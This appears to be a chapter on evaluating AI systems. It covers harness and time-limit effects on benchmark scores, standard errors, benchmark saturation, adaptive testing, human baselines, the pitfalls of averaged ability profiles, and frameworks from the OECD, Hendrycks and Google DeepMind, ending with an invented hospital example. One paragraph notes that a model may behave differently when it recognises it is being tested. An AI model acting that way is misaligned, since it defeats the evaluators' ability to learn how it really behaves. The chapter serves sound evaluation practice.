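Changing the harness partway through a series of tests can make models seem to improve when they haven't. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to its harness, software environment and computing limits. Epoch AI retested the main models because a chart mixing old and new results would have shown gains that came from the upgrade rather than the models. Epoch AI also uses only 484 of the 500 problems because the rest don't run reliably on its machines, while the published result for GPT-5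 used 477.

Limits on time and computing are part of the test too. Dan and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of 642 attempts, but its solution at that point passed in 65 of them. A longer limit could therefore have added at most 13 tasks, or two percentage points, to its score. A tester who can't do this calculation can double the limits for a sample of items and see whether the score rises.

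Since the harness affects the score, the tester has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, because companies often don't disclose the parts and it may be impossible to separate them. They accept the odd consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

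The purpose of a test usually determines how to set it up. A firm that buys a finished assistant should test it as sold. A software company that needs a model for its own product should try each candidate inside that product. The choice is harder for a researcher who wants to know what a model can do in principle. Giving every model the same harness can be unfair, since CORE-Agent, for example, suited one model much better than another. GPT-5.4 could solve every CORE-Bench task in at least one harness, so failure in a single harness is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

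A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is taking a test, perhaps because the documents are unusually tidy or the customer has an obviously invented name. This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model follows a company's rules, than for tests of ability, such as whether it can solve an equation. Using material from real work makes the model less likely to recognise the test. A firm can also compare the test results with a sample of what the model later does in ordinary use.

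### How many items a comparison needs

If a model answers a proportion p of n items correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. On 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.3 points. A 95% margin is roughly two standard errors, so the score could plausibly be off by 8 points either way with 100 items and by 2.5 with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

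The difference between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score. If both models score about 80% on separate sets of 100 items, each score has a standard error of 4 points. The standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so even a 10-point lead could be due to chance.

Giving both models the same items makes the comparison more precise, because the tester can ignore the items on which they agree. Suppose that model A gets 84 of 100 items right and model B gets 76. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the difference is too small to show which model is better. But suppose the models' results differed on only 12 items, with A right on ten and B right on two. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. This calculation requires the results for each item, which is a good reason to keep them.

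The formula covers only the uncertainty from which items happened to be in the test. It doesn't account for wrong official answers, contamination or an unsuitable harness. It also assumes that the items are independent, and it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, it gives a standard error of zero for Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on 39 tasks, but Nadgir and colleagues use a better method to calculate that the model's true success rate could be as low as 91%.

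### How saturation hides differences

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index for 2026 that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". The few hard items left on a saturated test hardly affect the total score. On the 642 tasks of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were only 2 points apart, at 96.9% and 94.9%. On the 51 hardest tasks they were 31 points apart, at 90.2% and 58.8%. They did about equally well on the others.

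Dan and colleagues chose the hard tasks partly because models had failed them, which may exaggerate the gap somewhat. But the 31-point gap is much too large to be due to chance, since the standard error for a score around 60% on 51 tasks is about 7 points.

Nearly half of widely used text benchmarks may be saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of the top five models on 60 benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Keeping the items private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

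The figure of 29 depends on an unusual calculation. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced n in the standard error with its square root. A 1,000-item test then counts as having about 32 items, and the standard error for a score of 80% rises from 1.3 points to 7. When they used the ordinary n, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five. Their index also measures only how close the top scores are, so it can count a test as saturated when every model does badly. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many have stopped being useful.

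A saturated test can still be used to compare models' costs and check their confidence, because neither requires hard items. GPT-5.3-Codex and a high-effort version of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Nadgir and colleagues also asked five models how confident they were after each task. The models averaged 32% confidence but succeeded 93% of the time, and their confidence barely distinguished their successes from their failures.

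### Adaptive tests and short forms

A long test is expensive. Zhuang and colleagues cite a cost of over $10,000 to run one model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Much of that money is spent on items that are far too easy or too hard for the model and so give almost no information about its ability.

An adaptive test skips most of these items. It needs a pool of items whose difficulty is known from earlier test takers' answers. The model first gets an item of medium difficulty, then a harder one if it answered correctly or an easier one if it didn't. After each answer, the software uses item response theory to update its estimate of the model's ability, and it stops when the estimate's standard error is small enough. The GMAT, an American admissions test for business schools, works this way.

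Adaptive testing can greatly reduce the number of items needed. If 25 items are exactly at the model's level and each has a discrimination of 1.5, they measure its ability with a standard error of 0.27 standard deviations. If the items were three standard deviations too easy, the same precision would take about 575. In practice the saving is smaller, because the model's level is unknown at the start and the pool may have few items near it. Adaptive testing can't make up for a saturated pool, which has no items near the model's level.

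A short form is a fixed selection of items meant to predict the score on the full test. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rate what each item demands, on scales from ADeLe. It then grouped items with similar demands, took one from each group and gave more weight to items from larger groups. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks, a short form of about 72 of the roughly 29,000 items (0.25%) predicted models' full scores with an average error of 3.2%. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, about 50 items (2%) gave an average error of 2.9%.

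Most of this saving comes from sampling rather than from the clever choice of items. By the standard error formula, a score from 72 randomly picked items would differ from a true score of 80% by just under 4 points on average. An error of about 3 points is fine for checking whether a model under development has got much better or worse. It is too large for choosing between two leading models that are 2 points apart, and it is larger than GPT-4o's score on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

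Short forms also give imprecise scores for separate abilities. A 72-item form split evenly across six benchmarks has 12 items for each, and a score of 80% on 12 items has a standard error of more than 11 points.

Other methods choose items based on which ones earlier models got wrong. This works as long as new models fail in similar ways. If old models that could do long division could always do short division too, the shortened test might include only long division. A new model that had learned one without the other would get a misleading score. Adaptive tests have the same weakness, because item difficulties estimated from one group of test takers may not hold for another (a failure of measurement invariance). A tester should occasionally give the full test to a few of the newest models and check that the shortened test still predicts their scores.

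### What "human level" depends on

The meaning of a claim that AI has reached human level on a test depends on which people took the test and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Burnell and colleagues want people to get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. They propose a broad sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, but a hospital would learn more by comparing the AI with nurses.

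People's motivation is easy to overlook. Unlike models, people get bored, and someone paid a flat fee for a two-hour test has a reason to finish in 20 minutes. A bonus for correct answers encourages people to try, and METR and ARC Prize both paid one. However, both left out people who gave up, which makes the human result look better.

Time limits and tools can change people's results as much as a harness changes a model's. Nadgir and colleagues had five people with master's degrees in data science try to reproduce results from 20 papers, with three hours per attempt. In half of their 50 attempts they could use a GPT-5.4 assistant, and in the other half they could search the web but not use AI. With the assistant they finished in about half the time. About a fifth of the attempts without it ran out of time, so a longer limit would have raised the human success rate. The study is small, and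 the five were among its authors, but it shows that the human baseline for such work depends heavily on whether people may use AI. An employer will usually want to compare an AI working alone with staff who have their normal tools, which may now include AI.

Even with one sample and one set of conditions, there are several ways to state the result. Suppose that 100 adults take a test on understanding contracts, and that the ten who score 90 are lawyers:

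| Score out of 100 | Number of people | Share who score lower |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0% |
| 40 | 30 | 30% |
| 50 | 20 | 60% |
| 70 | 10 | 80% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% |

The average score is 47. A model that scores 60 is 13 points above the average, does better than 80% of the people and is 30 points below the lawyers. A company could truthfully advertise it as better than the average person, even though a critic could point out that it falls far short of an expert.

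These measures can also differ on what counts as typical. A model that scores 45 is below average but beats 60 of the 100 people, because the lawyers raise the average. Percentiles also change unevenly. Improving from 35 to 45 moves a model from the 30th percentile to the 60th, while improving from 51 to 69 leaves its percentile unchanged. If the tester had recruited only lawyers, a model that scored 69 would rank last. GPT-4 also ranked lower on the bar exam when Martínez compared it with people who had passed.

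The best sample for a decision about a particular job is usually the people who do that job. The office manager who wants an assistant to summarise reports could ask several staff to summarise the same reports with their usual tools and deadlines. The manager should look at each person's result as well as the average, since the assistant may do better than one colleague and worse than another.

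## Combining several tests into a profile of abilities

For most sets of tests, the average score means very little, even when each test was given fairly, and relying on it can be dangerous for some decisions. Testers usually average the scores because most readers want one number.

### What goes wrong with an average

Some results can't be averaged because they are in different units. A time horizon is in hours, a blind trial of robots gives a ranking, and most benchmarks give percentages. Even percentages are not interchangeable, since the size of a lead means different things on different tests. Here are two models with invented scores:

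| | Reading | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Model Q | 87% | 55% | 71% |

Suppose model P scores 95% on a reading test and 45% on a programming test, while model Q scores 87% and 55%. Q has the higher average, 71% to 70%. Now suppose that models in general average 90% on the reading test with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 50% on the programming test with a standard deviation of 20. P is 1.25 standard deviations above average in reading and 0.25 below in programming, a mean of +0.5. Q is 0.75 below and 0.25 above, a mean of −0.25. P is ahead on this scale because its eight-point lead in reading is two standard deviations, while Q's ten-point lead in programming is only half of one. But the new scale depends on which other models the tester included. Adding a dozen models with low reading scores would widen the spread in reading and shrink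 P's lead, even though P's and Q's own test scores would be the same.

An average can also count one ability twice. If two of five tests rank models in nearly the same order, as many reasoning and knowledge benchmarks do, whatever they both measure gets two fifths of the weight.

Finally, an average lets a strength make up for a weakness. That is reasonable when a school adds up marks for a prize, but not when deciding whether a pilot is fit to fly, because excellent navigation doesn't make up for being unable to land.

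An ability profile avoids some of this by reporting the scores side by side. Its designers still have to decide which abilities to include, how to test each one and what scale to use. Three frameworks published since 2025 differ considerably in these choices.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work. They consist of nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do in the area a scale covers. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, typical tasks are keeping accounts (level 1), searching for product reviews (level 2), summarising information (level 3), helping elderly people in changing surroundings (level 4) and arguing a legal case (level 5).

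OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that each scale would ideally be based on tests that allow people and AI to be compared. Few such tests exist, so a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists used whatever evidence they could find. Standard benchmarks are often available for the middle levels, but the experts mostly relied on their own estimates for the upper levels.

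The evidence was much better for some scales than for others. For vision, the experts examined 120 applications from a database of over 600. Half performed at level 2, only three reached level 4 and none reached level 5, so the experts rated AI vision at 3. For metacognition, they estimated how much self-assessment each question in three benchmarks required and compared this with models' results, much as ADeLe does. For creativity, the OECD acknowledges that no comprehensive benchmark exists, and the experts worked from examples of AI's output.

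In late 2024, 25 outside researchers reviewed the indicators. Some looked at the whole framework and others at a single scale in their own field. The experts had fixed these ratings by November 2024:

| Scale | Level | What the experts found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Sound analytical reasoning, and answers free of invented content |
| Social interaction | 2 | A body, a sense of identity and good social perception |
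| Problem solving | 2 | Reliable work on problems described in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | Judging its own work and adapting it to the setting |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Judging its own knowledge and using unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning step by step from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Coping with large changes in lighting and in the objects |
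| Manipulation | 2 | Handling varied objects in cluttered, changing places |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Jobs with several steps, and reliable work alongside people |

Each of these nine ratings is the level of the best AI of any kind in that area, and no single system has all nine. AlphaZero, the game-playing program, earned the 3 for creativity, while language models were typically at 2. Specialised planning programs earned the 2 for problem solving, while language models were closer to 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle.

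The rule for awarding a level is also loose. OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to "consistently and reliably" show most aspects of a level, but the chapter on method requires all aspects. Language models got a 3 for language although they invented facts and could not learn as they went along. That rating fits only the rule that requires most aspects.

The levels also don't match across scales. The metacognition scale places AI's ability to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3, while the knowledge scale places the end of hallucinations at level 5. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the levels. The nine ratings average 2.4, but that figure has no useful meaning because the levels only show order, and the steps between them differ in size.

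The ratings are two years old and predate nearly all the models that reason at length. The OECD planned to publish a first update at the beginning of 2026, start a monthly survey of experts that year, and begin work on new tests in 2027. In June 2026 the project's web page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new edition, and in July the OECD still described the indicators as a beta version. The scales still help explain to a minister what AI might learn to do next, but the ratings are too old to show what it can do in December 2026.

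The OECD has applied the scales to jobs. Its *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives the example of a teacher who adapts lessons to different students. This task requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving, so AI at level 3 in language and level 2 in the other two falls short on all three. In *The OECD AI exposure measure*, the OECD (2026) combines such shortfalls across the nine scales into an "AI Capability Gap". A small gap means AI is close to what the job requires.

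Office and administrative support has the smallest gap, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives gaps of 2.0 for production jobs, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for legal work and for education, and 6.4 for community and social services. The OECD stresses that these are not forecasts of job losses. It has published no newer ratings, so the figures are presumably based on those from 2024. If so, the gap for legal work is probably too large by now. A total also doesn't show whether AI falls slightly short of a job's requirements on several scales or far short on one.

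### "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single score for how close an AI system is to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Ten domains count for 10% each, and a system that passes everything scores 100%.

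| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are adapted from tests for people. For example, the system has to say which of two notes is higher, or whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy. To test memory storage, someone asks the system to recreate a layout they looked at together the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues supply descriptions and examples, and expect testers to use the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also means that two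 people can grade the same system differently, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

Much of the total score comes from passing thresholds. To earn the 2 points for common sense, for example, a system must exceed 85% on one benchmark and 80% on another. A model that narrowly misses either threshold gets zero, the same as one that guesses. In science, a system earns full marks if it is good at any two of physics, chemistry and biology.

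Both models in the table are long out of date. In August 2026 the project's website still showed scores only for these two, so no current model has an official score.

Critics have mostly attacked the choices used to turn the theory into a number. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grants that the list of domains comes from a theory that the framework's designers cannot rewrite to suit themselves. But the designers did choose the weights, how to combine the scores, and how to adapt human tests to machines, and those choices affect the verdict.

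Weighting the domains equally gives the abilities inside them very unequal weights. Planning counts for 1% of the total, the same as musical judgement, while the three memory domains count for 30%. Speed counts for 10%, although Kyllonen would give it less weight for AI and Hernández-Orallo would leave it out. Without speed, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 60% and GPT-4's would stay at 27%.

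A different reading of the same theory changes the result much more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll, but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and splits the other half among four kinds of reasoning. A perfect reasoner without a body would score 50%. The same system could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, which deliberately leaves out physical abilities.

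The objection that human categories may not fit machines applies here too. The results of Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that an engineer can't tell from a low working memory score whether a model fails to hold information or fails to use it.

### Can a stricter average help?

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, accepts the ten domains but objects to adding them up, because a system could look general while failing completely at one of them. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

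$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Each s is a domain score, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean (multiply the n scores and take the nth root), and at p = −1 the harmonic mean. GPT-5 gets 58%, 16% and 0% on these three, though the 58% is one point above its current total. Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

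The 16% depends heavily on GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces that score with a tiny number, in effect a millionth of full marks. Using a hundredth instead would have given 39%, and nobody can measure memory finely enough to choose between the two. Fourati also imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for storage. Its ordinary average would be 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%.

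Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because the grid puzzles in that test do not involve hearing or long-term memory. GPT-6.2 has since solved nearly all of them, but this does little to show that the model is close to general intelligence.

Fourati is right that the ordinary average hides a total failure in one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this themselves. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall and 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

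### Google DeepMind's proposal

The framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 covers ten faculties and doesn't combine them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they would still measure it.

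The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. Developers have not seen these tasks, and an independent party has checked them. Testers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

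Percentiles from a single sample of people make scores on different tests comparable, since the 70th percentile in memory and the 70th in reasoning refer to the same group. But percentiles have a ceiling, so two systems that both outscore everyone in the sample get the same percentile even if one is much better than the other.

A system can score at the median on every faculty in such a profile and still be beaten by most people on at least one. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample, but this is true only of each faculty separately. Suppose that people's scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5. Only about one person in 11 would then be below the median on all ten, and the other ten would each beat the median system on at least one. By the same reasoning, only about one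 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, so that standard is much stricter than being an average adult.

In "A Definition of AGI", Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long prompts as workarounds that mask a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools. An assistant that saves notes and looks up yesterday's shopping list could therefore do badly at memory under the first framework and well under the second.

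So far this is only a proposal. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Google DeepMind was still collecting tests for several faculties through its Kaggle competition when the framework came out. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers have yet to show how weakness in a faculty affects real work.

| | OECD indicators | "A Definition of AGI" | Google DeepMind's framework |
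|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Nine scales, including robotics | Ten domains, none physical | Ten faculties |
| Unit | Levels 1 to 5 | Points out of 10 | Percentile among people |
| Human standard | Full human ability | A well-educated adult | A sample of adults with upper secondary education |
| Results | Best AI of each kind, late 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None for a real system |
| Best use | Explaining AI's progress to policy makers | Spotting gaps in a general model | Comparing a system with people, once the tests exist |

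None of the three is meant for choosing a product. The OECD calls its indicators "too broad for evaluating specific AI applications", and Burnell and colleagues consider testing a system on the actual work critical before deploying it. A buyer can still build a profile from tests of the abilities the job needs.

### A hospital chooses an assistant

This example and all its numbers are invented. A hospital admits 100 patients a day, many with records of several hundred pages, and is choosing between two AI assistants to summarise each record on one page.

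The hospital starts by writing down the claim it needs to support, which is that a doctor who reads the summary without opening the record will miss nothing that should change the patient's treatment that day. The claim does not cover diagnosis or advice, so the hospital doesn't need to test those.

Next, the hospital picks the abilities the work requires from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's list of 14. As with the engineering report, these are comprehension and expression, attention, quantitative reasoning, and enough metacognition to flag doubtful entries. If some pages were scans of handwriting, it would add visual processing.

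The staff build 200 items for each of five tests from old records. They remove names and change details so that no model can have seen the items. For each item, the assistant writes its normal summary in the ward's software, and the marker checks how it dealt with one particular detail.

| Test | Example of what the marker checks |
|---|---|
| Single facts | The patient's mother had breast cancer. Does the summary say that the patient did? |
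| Scattered facts | One letter starts a drug, another doubles the dose and a third stops it. Does the summary list the drug as current? |
| Numbers | Kidney function has fallen in four tests running, though each result is within the normal range. Does the summary mention the fall? |
| Clarity | Could a doctor act on the summary without reading it twice? |
| Contradictions | One page records a penicillin allergy and another says "no known allergies". Does the summary point this out? |

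Doctors judge clarity. An AI judge can mark the other four because each depends on a definite fact. The doctors check a sample of its marks.

The hospital rejects several tests that vendors like to quote. A medical licensing exam mainly tests knowledge and clinical judgement, so a model could pass it and still overlook page 212. A general index of capability is no more suitable, because it mixes in programming and mathematics. The OECD's scales list summarising as a level 3 task and put AI at level 3, but that rating doesn't show whether a summary will include the allergy.

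Before seeing any results, the hospital sets a minimum score for each test, based on how much harm a mistake could do. Twelve of its doctors then summarise a share of the same records in the time they normally have.

| Test | Assistant A | Assistant B | Doctors | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 99% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Scattered facts | 98% | 92% | 90% | 85% |
| Numbers | 98% | 93% | 94% | 88% |
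| Clarity | 97% | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| Contradictions | 73% | 90% | 91% | 85% |
| **Average** | **93%** | **92%** | **92%** | |

Assistant A has a higher average score than Assistant B and the doctors, but it is the only one of the three that fails. With 200 items, its 73% on contradictions has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so bad luck doesn't explain the result. If one record in 20 contains a contradiction of this kind, the ward sees five a day. Assistant A would miss about nine a week, compared with three or four for Assistant B and about three for the doctors. The doctor reading the summary would have no warning, because a page that wrongly states "no known allergies" looks just like a correct one.

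A different kind of average would not have helped much. The geometric mean still puts Assistant A slightly ahead, at 92.4% to 92.0%, because 73% is not low enough to reduce it much. Giving contradictions double weight puts B ahead, but A still scores 90%, which looks respectable. The weakness disqualifies Assistant A because of what happens to patients. A separate minimum score can take that into account, unlike any formula based only on the five percentages.

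A's vendor can also use the profile to improve the assistant. The vendor could show it pairs of pages that contradict each other and ask whether they disagree. If it usually says yes, it can spot contradictions but leaves them out of its summaries, and better instructions may be enough to fix that. The hospital would then have to test the new version on new records.

The hospital then tests Assistant B on the whole job. Assistant B summarises 150 complete records, and two doctors compare each summary with the record and find no serious errors. But with only 150 records, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 2%, or two patients a day. The hospital therefore adopts Assistant B for a narrower purpose than it had planned. Doctors use the summary to get to know the patient, but they still check allergies and current drugs in the record itself, and report every mistake they find.
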